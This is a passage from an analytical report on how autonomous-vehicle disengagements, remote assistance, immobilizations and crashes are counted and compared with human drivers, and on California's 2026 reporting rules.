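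They also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others after allowing for mileage. They gave each car its own multiplier, with an average of 1, and checked whether the multipliers varied. They found almost no sign of variation in any of the four fleets. This is mildly reassuring about the Poisson intervals, but most cars had very few disengagements. Cruise averaged one for every two cars, which leaves little chance of spotting an unusually troublesome car. The test also can't detect a difficult junction or a bad software version that affected every car in the fleet.

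A richer version of this model could correct for roads and companies together. Zheng and colleagues give its standard form, in which each recorded condition multiplies the rate:

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + …)

Each *z* describes a condition, such as 1 for city driving and 0 for freeway driving, and each *β* is estimated from the data. For programmes X and Y, the *β* for city driving would be about 3.0, which multiplies the rate by about 20 (*e*^3.0), and the *β* for being programme Y would be about −0.7, which halves it. Hong and colleagues could not fit this model because the California data did not include speed, driving environment or vehicle model. Even with those data, the model would count a cautious driver's needless takeovers as failures of the car unless someone had sorted the interventions first.

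Zoox's later history shows how badly a trend can mislead. In 2017 it had a disengagement every 160 miles, according to The Robot Report. Over the next two years it averaged one every 1,686 miles, without improving during that time, and in 2020 it had one every 1,627. At that rate, Zoox would have had about 720 disengagements in the 1.2 million miles it drove in 2025, but it reported 20. Better software, easier roads and narrower reporting could each explain part of the difference, which no one could have predicted from the earlier counts.

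### Why a falling trend cannot support a safety claim

Zhao and colleagues point out that a rate can fall over several years even if some individual updates make the car worse. Anyone deciding whether to trust the car needs to know about the current version, and a forecast based on earlier versions is least reliable right after a change.

A forecasting model with a good record may still be unsuitable for regulators, because it can miss the updates they most need to be warned about. If 49 of a company's last 50 updates improved the software and the other made it much more dangerous, a model that always predicted a small improvement would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed the dangerous update.

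Zhao and colleagues say that a developer could still rely on a trend if it had sound evidence that every update reduces dangerous failures, but nobody has yet found a way to show this, and it may be impossible. Repeating old test cases on each new version would help, as would extensive simulation before release. They also suggest using a forecast as a starting belief and combining it with later evidence from the road. That would first require removing needless disengagements from the data and adding dangers that nobody noticed. The forecasting model would also need a record of being right at 99% confidence, and researchers have rarely checked such models at that level.

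Disengagements are much more common than deaths or serious injuries. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 are enough to measure its disengagement rate to within about 15%. Measuring a rate of fatal crashes that precisely would take far more driving, so the disengagement rate is a tempting substitute.

### How many miles would demonstrate safety?

In *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report that Consumer Watchdog later quoted, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving the direct approach would need. They used the 2013 American death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. By the rule of three, the minimum is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

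That assumes perfect luck. The report also covers less favourable cases and less severe outcomes.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

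Estimating a rate to within 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, and a safer car would need even more. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show by test driving alone, before release, that their cars are as safe as human drivers, at least for deaths and injuries.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is right for small counts. With three events, the normal approximation gives an interval that extends below zero. But the 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation, and Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 events.

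Fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars in their example. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix alone. *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site, gives a rate of 0.58 injury crashes per million miles there, against 1.98 for an average human driver. That works out to about 40 crashes where human drivers would have had about 136, a difference too large to be chance. The comparison comes from Waymo's own research, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that current robotaxi data reflect limited operating conditions. Deaths remain harder to assess. The newspaper describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so an analyst can't exclude these crashes and count zero deaths for Waymo.

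### Starting from what is already known

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that this knowledge should count, provided nobody exaggerates it. A simple, separately verified system that stops the car when the main software fails would justify some initial confidence.

Bayesian statistics combines such an initial belief with test results. Normally the analyst has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which requires far more detail than anyone can justify. When deaths are so rare that the tests may record none, the invented details can determine the answer. **Conservative Bayesian inference** asks for much less. In the authors' version, an assessor states only

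- a goal *G*, the death rate that the engineers were trying to achieve
- the probability *θ* that they have achieved it
- the lowest death rate that is physically plausible, since even perfect software can't prevent every mechanical failure.

Many detailed beliefs fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test, and reports that level of confidence.

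Suppose the car must be at least as safe as a human driver, whose death rate is *H*, and has driven *n* miles without a death. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just does so. A car that fails to meet it is barely worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to expose by testing. The confidence that the car is safe enough is then approximately

*θe*^(−*Gn*) ÷ [*θe*^(−*Gn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*Hn*)]

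Someone who starts out 90% confident that a car meets a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers would be 95% confident after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. Confidence rises because a car that met the goal would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths over that distance, while a car no better than a human driver would have a 47% chance.

If the initial confidence is only 10%, the same claim requires 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. "95% confidence" also has a different meaning in each method. In the RAND calculation, it means that a car worse than the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian one, it means that the car has at least a 95% probability of meeting the benchmark, given the evidence and the initial belief.

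The weak point is *θ*, the assessor's confidence before testing. In the 69-million-mile example, most of the final confidence was there before the car drove at all, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no road testing. A developer benefits from a high starting figure. The method protects against careless mathematics, but someone independent still has to examine the evidence behind the 90%.

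Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates and new cities. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can count all of those miles towards it. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles with the new version, and one who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor starts with a weaker belief, that the new version is no worse than the old one, instead of 90% confidence that the car meets the goal. The same figures apply to a move from one city to another. A fleet's total mileage is therefore much weaker evidence about its latest software than it appears, unless there is strong evidence that the update did no harm.

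### Planning tests with trend models

Forecasts of disengagements are still useful to the people who run test programmes. If a team expects one disengagement every 10,000 miles and wants 50 examples to study, it should plan for about 500,000 miles. With 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, that takes 250 days. If the rate is falling, the team will need longer, and it may learn faster by moving to harder streets or using more simulation.

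Zhao and colleagues improved their forecasts of Waymo's disengagements by **recalibration**, which adjusts new predictions based on the errors in earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues cite a later study that used the California data to plan tests of whether a system meets a reliability target.

A team can also use a forecast to spot problems. A fleet that normally has five interventions a month would by chance have twelve or more in only about one month in 180. If that happens, the team should check the latest update, the routes and any new drivers. It should also investigate a month with fewer interventions than expected, because the drivers may have stopped watching.

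## What is left to count when no safety driver is aboard?

A car with no safety driver has no takeovers, but it still encounters the situations that used to cause them. It may handle them by itself, request advice from remote staff, stop and block the lane, or crash. Companies know how often each of these happens, but the public mostly learns about the crashes.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Some companies move the person out of the driver's seat first and out of the car later. Tesla did this in Austin, Texas, where it opened a robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). A trained safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat (Jacobs, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*) and could stop the car by pressing a button (Origo, 2026, *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető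 autók!*). In this report's terms, the monitor was an onboard operator, with much the same limits as a shuttle attendant with a stop button.

Tesla has not published how often its monitors intervened, and it had released no detailed disengagement data by September 2026 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). California's reports don't provide this data either, because Tesla logged no automated test miles in the state, although its cars carry paying passengers around San Francisco with a person behind the wheel.

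In January 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were driving with no monitor inside. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites a report that people in a second car appeared to follow and watch the robotaxis for the whole trip. Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik* describes these second cars as a stage between having monitors on board and having none at all. If someone in the second car could stop the robotaxi, the ride was still supervised. Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January, so its total may include some of these rides.

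The fleet then grew quickly, from a handful of driverless cars in January to about 25 in April, according to the website Understanding Robots (2026). By September, Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area and had begun using the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

### Crashes recorded under a monitor

Tesla's cars had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. Companies must file these reports under the **Standing General Order**, a 2021 NHTSA rule that covers crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). A crash must therefore be reported even if a monitor intervenes just before it.

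Nine crashes in 500,000 miles is one every 55,000 or so. Several news outlets compared this with an estimate of one crash per 200,000 miles for human drivers, and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed about four times as often. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, points out that the monitors had presumably prevented some crashes. In the earlier model, a record made under supervision shows *h*(1 − *s*), the dangers that get past both the software and the person. Without the person, it would show *h*. Dividing the nine crashes by 1 − *s* gives the number to expect from the same cars on their own:

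| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes in 500,000 miles without a monitor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 90% | 90 |

Nobody outside Tesla can tell which row applies. In Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix, simulations indicated that safety drivers prevented 27 contacts and that without them there would have been 46 instead of 19, about 2.4 times as many. A monitor who has only a stop button probably prevents fewer contacts.

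The comparison with human drivers may also be unfair to Tesla. The nine crashes include one at about 6 mph while reversing and one with an animal. A private driver might not have reported either, and the 200,000-mile figure only roughly adjusts for unreported crashes. Nine crashes are also too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% interval runs from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000.

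Boshouwers calls it encouraging that only two of the nine came in the last two months. If the cars drove the same distance in each of the five months, two or fewer would fall in the last two months by chance about 23% of the time.

### Advice and remote driving

In **remote assistance**, a person elsewhere sends the vehicle advice or new instructions but doesn't steer or brake it. In **remote driving**, a person elsewhere controls the vehicle's movement directly.

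Remote assistance doesn't appear in disengagement counts because automated mode stays on. In the earlier example, a test car is stuck behind a double-parked van. If a safety driver steers around the van, the company has a takeover to consider reporting. If the car is driverless, a remote agent looks at the camera images and suggests a path, and the car follows it. The software has failed at the same task without disengaging. A company that replaced a hundred such takeovers with a hundred pieces of remote advice would appear to have eliminated the problem, even though its software needed help just as often.

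In November 2023, after stopping its driverless service, Cruise said that its cars had started a remote-assistance session about every four to five miles, and that staff were helping a given car 2% to 4% of the time. At an average speed of 12 mph, that implies sessions of roughly 40 seconds. In 2020, Cruise had reported one disengagement every 28,520 miles, so the help sessions were more than 5,000 times as frequent. The cars and conditions had changed in three years, but most of that gap must come from counting different events. Cruise also said that many sessions began before it was clear that the car would need help, which makes them more like precautionary interventions than necessary ones.

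In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff helped. The replies include Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which states that the frequency "varies" and gives no number. According to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), none of the seven would disclose it. Four of the replies show the range of answers:

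| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Answer about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | It varies |
| May Mobility | No | It changes continually, and figures would not be comparable |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Skipped the question |
| Waymo | No | A trade secret, but falling per mile |

Tesla's staff can also send new routes, reboot the system or move the car a short distance. Tesla says in its letter that direct control lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, and that the car must be stationary when direct control begins. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

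Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" to judging its system. The company explained in its letter that a car may request advice even when it can confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to treating every request as a failure. But Waymo also told the senator that requests per mile had fallen because its software had improved. If that trend is evidence of progress, the numbers behind it are relevant to judging the system, but readers can't check them.

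Staffing figures are a poor guide to how often agents help the vehicles. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week, or about one agent-hour for every 340 miles. Those numbers would fit agents who answer 30-second requests without a pause, which means one request every 2.8 miles, or agents who are busy a tenth of the time, which means one every 28 miles.

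Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, believes companies hide the rate of remote-assistance requests because it would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. It might show that, but only if the requests were split by type. Waymo's agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and only some of these reflect how well the car drives.

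Bad advice can also create a danger that the software alone might have avoided. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their systems reject unsafe advice, but this car followed it. One such event doesn't show how often advice goes wrong, but a count of requests would miss the most important cases, in which a person gave the wrong answer and the car accepted it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations.

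### Stranded cars and automatic stops

When a car freezes at a junction during testing, a safety driver can take over and drive on. With no driver aboard, the car stays there until its software finds a way out, a remote agent suggests one, or someone comes to move it. These stops are the closest driverless counterpart to interventions, and California now collects reports of some of them as "vehicle immobilizations."

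Many of these stops are deliberate. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull safely off the freeway if a remote specialist doesn't respond, and Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. Like a precautionary takeover, such a stop may be unnecessary and still be the right decision given what the system could detect. A needless takeover mostly wastes the company's test time, but a stranded car delays everyone behind it. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

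The number of stops is a poor measure of how much a fleet blocks traffic because it ignores how long the stops last. Suppose one fleet has ten 30-second stops in 100,000 miles, and another has one 20-minute stop over the same distance. The second fleet has a tenth as many stops but blocks the road for four times as long.

Stops also happen in clusters. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) attributes public scrutiny of the cars in San Francisco to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage. Such an event can affect hundreds of cars at once. If 300 cars requested advice at the same time, and all 70 of Waymo's agents were free and took 30 seconds per request, the last car would wait two and a half minutes for an answer. The event would barely change the average rate per mile, because the fleet drives millions of miles in an ordinary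 week.

Counting stops also misses the times a car should have stopped but didn't, which are the driverless equivalent of missed interventions. In 2026, for example, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones.

Pulling over to stop can even make a crash worse. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer, but here the car should have stayed where it was, as a driver who knew she was underneath would have done. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully.

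### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The public cares most about crashes, and Waymo's fleet is now large enough for researchers to measure them. The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in a preprint that Teoh and colleagues have submitted to a journal. They used crash reports filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024.

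Before June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. Over half of American crashes in 2019 never reached the police. The researchers therefore narrowed down the reports in several steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents off public roads, those with a person driving, those that weren't really crashes, and two without a usable description. This left 736.
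3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
4. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in this period. The researchers compared the cars' crashes per million miles with human drivers' police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

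| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| **All four** | **64** | **1.28** | **4.06** |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The two overall rates weight the cities differently, since Waymo drove over half its miles in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, which still makes Waymo's rate 67% lower.

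The judgement in step 3 matters much more. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases. Counting only the 25 definite ones gives 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 driverless contacts that remained after step 2 gives 7.4, well above the human figure, but this compares every scrape by a Waymo car with only the crashes that people report. Teoh and colleagues rightly included the "maybe" cases to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate. Still, records showed police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, so the sorting was imperfect.

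The study has other limits:

- **Roads and conditions.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's San Francisco service covered roughly the city, while the human figures also included Oakland and other surrounding areas. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit or time of day, so they could not correct for this.
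- **Injuries.** Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside who could have been hurt.
- **Deaths.** Waymo had no fatal crashes. At the human rate it would have had about 1.1 in that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.
- **Scope.** The study says nothing about freeways, later software or other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report their mileage, and Waymo was the only one that had published enough of it.

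If driverless cars often braked hard for no reason, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes was 40% lower than the rate for human drivers, though the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Waymo's later figures also show a reduction, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, or 841 fewer. That works out to about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Because Waymo produced both the crash count and the benchmark, the smaller IIHS study remains the better evidence.

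### Did intervention rates predict driverless safety?

Cruise and Waymo had similar disengagement rates in California in 2020 but very different results once they operated without drivers. Among the largest programmes that year, Waymo's rate was the lowest and Cruise's the second lowest, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Three years later, Cruise had lost its driverless permits, while Waymo went on to build the record described above.

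Two companies are too few to establish or rule out a correlation between the 2020 ranking and later safety. Waymo ranked slightly ahead in 2020 and was safer later, but a random ranking would have had a 1 in 2 chance of getting the order right. With four companies, that chance would fall to 1 in 24, so a perfect match would be some evidence of a correlation.

Even as an anecdote, the pair is hard to interpret. Cruise's software, streets and fleet changed greatly after 2020. Its suspension followed one terrible crash and a dispute over disclosure, so it doesn't measure how often the cars crashed. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a rate without the mileage. The crash forms were also inconsistent. Both companies used remote assistance, but the forms listed a remote operator for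 Cruise's driverless crashes and no operator for Waymo's.

Waymo's history gives little support to the idea that disengagement rates predict crashes. Its miles per disengagement rose more than twentyfold between Google's first report and 2020, then fell by about a third by 2025. Its crash rate relative to human drivers changed far less, with studies from 2017, 2024 and 2026 finding it 64%, 55% and 68% lower. The studies used different methods, and the first covered cars with safety drivers, who would have prevented many crashes however often the software failed.

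Zoox may provide another test of whether disengagement rates predict driverless safety. If they do, Zoox's cars should be considerably safer than Waymo's, because they drove three times as many miles per disengagement in 2025. Zoox had only about 100 of its custom-built vehicles in 2026, so it could take years to find out.

### Why crash counts come too late

Crash rates measure safety more directly than intervention rates do, but a company has to put driverless cars on the road to get them. Understanding Robots calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people want to know whether a system is safe before they allow it to operate at scale. The data are also slow to analyse. IIHS published its results in July 2026, 19 months after the last crash it studied, and the researchers say that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

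Small fleets have too few crashes to judge their safety. In July 2026, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla didn't define "notable". If a notable incident meant a crash that someone would report to the police, human drivers at the IIHS rate would have averaged about 1.5 over that distance, and would have had none about 21% of the time. If it meant an injury crash, they would have had none 57% of the time.

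Tesla's later claims cover much more driving:

| Date in 2026 | Miles claimed |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 unsupervised |
| 3 September | 1 million unsupervised |
| 18 October | 3.1 million driverless |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" |

The October figure is the most informative. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in those 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Even at the lower human rate in the IIHS study, about 4.6 would be expected, with only a 1% chance of having none. If Tesla's count is complete, this is evidence that its cars injured people less often than human drivers would have. The evidence is much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, because Tesla estimated that human drivers would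 have hit only about 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance.

Two-thirds of the miles were in Austin, and only 46,262 were in Miami. No outside researcher has yet checked the record the way IIHS checked Waymo's. NHTSA was looking into reports that the cars had exceeded speed limits near schools. None of those episodes involved a collision, so a crash count would not include them. Kothari notes that the December total may also include supervised driving, which would make it unsuitable for this calculation.

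How long a company must wait to show that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers depends mostly on the size of its fleet. If its cars were exactly as safe as Waymo's were in the IIHS study, it would need about 2.3 million driverless miles to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. Tesla's 25 cars in April, at 100 miles a day each, would take two and a half years to cover that distance. The 739 it had in Texas by October could do it in a month. RAND calculated that showing the same for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles.

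## How should interventions be reported?

California stopped asking for disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies now report takeovers made in response to a system failure, driverless vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking by the automated driving system, and miles driven in automated mode. The new reports fix several faults of the old ones, but they leave out most interventions.

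### What California now collects

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules, delayed the new reports until 120 days after the rules took effect. The DMV's memo to the industry, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives the starting date as 26 August 2026. Companies that test vehicles report monthly. Those with deployment permits report quarterly, and their first reports were due by 30 September. A company with no events must report that.

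| Report | What counts | Main details required |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver took over in response to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably | Date, time, coordinates, cause |
| Immobilizations | A driverless vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, could not continue, and had to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or remotely | Location, vehicle, speed limit, minutes stopped, attempts to move it, how it finally moved |
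| Hard braking | The system cut the speed by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Location, vehicle, type of object, distance, closing speed, speed lost, hardest braking |
| Miles | Driving in automated mode on public roads | Each vehicle's total, separately for testing with and without a driver |

A system failure can occur in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, and degraded performance counts too. The company describes the cause in plain language under headings such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. It must report every failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. The department can then ask for the steering and braking commands, camera footage, and sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event.

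Because the hard-braking rule combines several thresholds, braking at exactly 5 m/s² for half a second is not reportable. It slows the car by only 2.5 m/s, so a reportable event has to be slightly harder or longer, such as 6 m/s² for half a second. The reported details also help show whether the braking was excessive. If a test car approaches a stationary object 40 metres ahead at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², the earlier formula shows that it needed only 10² ÷ (2 × 40), or 1.25 m/s². If the company reports "no recognized object", the software may have braked unnecessarily.

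Immobilization reports must also state whether the vehicle blocked emergency services, stood on rail tracks, or was stuck within 50 metres of another vehicle from the same company.

The mileage reports also now let analysts leave out driverless miles when they calculate how often test drivers took over. About 4.2 million of the more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 had no driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing that June.

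The state also collects more data from vehicles in commercial service. A bill summarised by LegiPlex would have extended disengagement reports to deployed vehicles. The 2026 rules instead require deployed driverless fleets to report immobilizations and miles traveled, but not hard braking. The reporting sections set deadlines for companies but none for the department to publish the results.

### Why the department dropped disengagements

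Before it decided to abolish the old reports, the California DMV proposed in April 2025 to broaden disengagement reporting and make it monthly. Companies objected, and the department withdrew that part of the proposal in December. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the change to commenters who wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations".

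Companies argued that, of the measures under discussion, disengagements were the least connected to safety, because drivers often switch off the system for routine or discretionary reasons. The California DMV accepted this in its final explanation and wrote that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It had earlier promised that the new measures would give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events".

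The department's conclusion is well supported. Apple's and Valeo's figures made little sense as measures of software quality, and Waymo's rate worsened while its driverless service grew. But the department's explanation wrongly describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, when the definition was much narrower.

If companies were reporting routine deactivations, the department could have told them to stop, or put those events in a separate category. Companies applied the old definition inconsistently, which was a reason to fix it, but takeovers by drivers who thought they were in danger may still provide useful information.

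Although outsiders learn less about testing under the change, it could make testing safer, an advantage that the department barely mentions. Urmson and other critics had warned that publishing disengagement rates puts pressure on drivers to wait before taking over. The change removes some of that pressure, because a driver who brakes as a precaution no longer makes her employer's public record look worse unless she was responding to a system failure.

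### What the new rules leave out

Companies still decide which events fit the definition. The hypothetical events below show where the old and new rules differ and where both are unclear.

| Event | Old disengagement rule | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor stops sending data and the driver responds to the alert | Yes | Yes, as a system failure |
| The driver brakes for a hatchback that the software had already begun to slow for | Unclear | Probably not |
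| Software with no broken part misjudges a pedestrian, and the driver brakes in time | Yes | Unclear |
| The software brakes at 6 m/s² for nothing on a 40 mph road, and the driver does not act | No | Yes, as hard braking |
| A driverless car stops in a lane and a person drives it away | Unclear | Yes, as an immobilization |
| A driverless car stops in a lane and drives on after remote advice | No | Probably not |
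| The driver fails to act, and the car passes a cyclist with 30 cm to spare | No | No |

The third event is the most worrying. In the Tempe crash, no part of Uber's software was broken, but its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the same test had taken place in California and the safety driver had looked up and braked in time, Uber would have had to report the takeover under the old rule, because safety plainly required it. Under the new rule, Uber would first have to decide whether software that worked as designed had malfunctioned.

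The department could reasonably count an intervention even when no part has broken, because its definition includes degraded performance and the list of causes includes other road users' actions. But the definition's central word is "malfunction", so a company also has an argument for reading it narrowly.

The choice can greatly change a company's figures. Suppose its drivers take over 200 times in 100,000 miles: 10 times because a component failed, 40 because working software misjudged something, and 150 as a precaution. On the narrow reading, the company reports only the 10 component failures as system failures, or one every 10,000 miles; if it also includes the software misjudgments, as on the broad reading, it reports 50, or one every 2,000 miles. Two honest companies with identical cars could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of five, the kind of problem that made the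 old reports so hard to compare.

Under the rule about simulations, a company can't leave out a failure because the replay ended harmlessly, but it can still use the replay to decide whether there was a failure. If the simulated car stops comfortably for the hatchback, an engineer may conclude that nothing malfunctioned. That conclusion will often be correct, but the department can't check it because it won't see the event.

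Precautionary takeovers are worth reporting even if most of them prevent nothing. As the TreeIRL road tests showed, they can reveal that a car brakes late or drives in a way that frightens the people inside. They are also the only events from which an auditor could find dangers that the company wrongly dismissed.

The immobilization rule has a similar gap. According to the Assembly committee, the department learned of immobilized cars only through social media and the news until the new reports began. San Francisco officials had complained that driverless cars blocked lanes for minutes or even hours, and they thought many late-night stops went unreported because few people were around to see them. Regular reports from the companies are better than relying on passers-by.

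But the definition covers only vehicles that someone had to retrieve or drive. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The committee notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot. Cars that resumed by themselves or after remote advice would fall outside the definition even if they had blocked a street for half an hour. Confusingly, the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way an immobilization can end. The department should state that such stops count, at least when they last longer than two minutes.

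The braking rule applies only on faster roads because the department considered unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision there. This is sensible for rear-end collisions but does little for shuttle passengers, since a sudden stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor even at low speed. The Fairfax shuttle's emergency stops, at about 0.3 *g* (2.9 m/s²) on streets with a 25 mph limit, would not have required a report. The rule also covers only braking by the automated driving system, so a safety driver who brakes just as hard does not trigger a report.

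### Other ways to report safety

Waymo proposed that the department compare companies' crashes with those of human drivers, much as the IIHS study did. The department called this a compelling alternative to disengagements, but had two good reasons for rejecting it as a general requirement. Small fleets have too few crashes for a meaningful comparison, and the department wanted information almost in real time.

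Under the British government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, organisations should record whether a vehicle was in automated or manual mode, along with its speed and its steering and braking commands, so that investigators can establish who was in control at the time of an incident. The code is guidance and does not create an annual public table of takeovers. Britain therefore avoids misleading rankings, but its public has less information than Californians had.

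Industry guidance has moved away from disengagements as well. In 2021, AVSC recommended assessing automated driving systems by measures such as crashes, traffic violations, safe distances from other road users and abrupt acceleration. These measures describe what the vehicle did, whoever was supervising it. During testing, however, they reflect the car and the driver together, so poor software can score well if the safety driver is good.

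RAND had described the same difficulty in its 2018 framework, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, by Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues. The framework separated lagging measures, such as crashes, from leading measures, such as disengagements, which may indicate risk before anyone is hurt. It warned that using disengagements as a public measure could discourage companies from disengaging when they should. It also proposed measuring "roadmanship", roughly a vehicle's ability to avoid creating hazards and respond well to those that others create. That would be closer to what the public wants to know, but it still has to be defined precisely enough to measure.

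### A minimum report

None of these approaches alone lets a reader separate the quality of the software from the behaviour of the safety drivers. The problems from earlier sections suggest what a report would need to make this possible.

| Item | What the company should report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Whether a person took over, the system asked for help, or the vehicle stopped itself | Readers mix up interventions with handovers and automatic stops |
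| Type and severity | What the vehicle did wrong, if anything, and how close it came to harm | A missed turn counts as much as a missed pedestrian |
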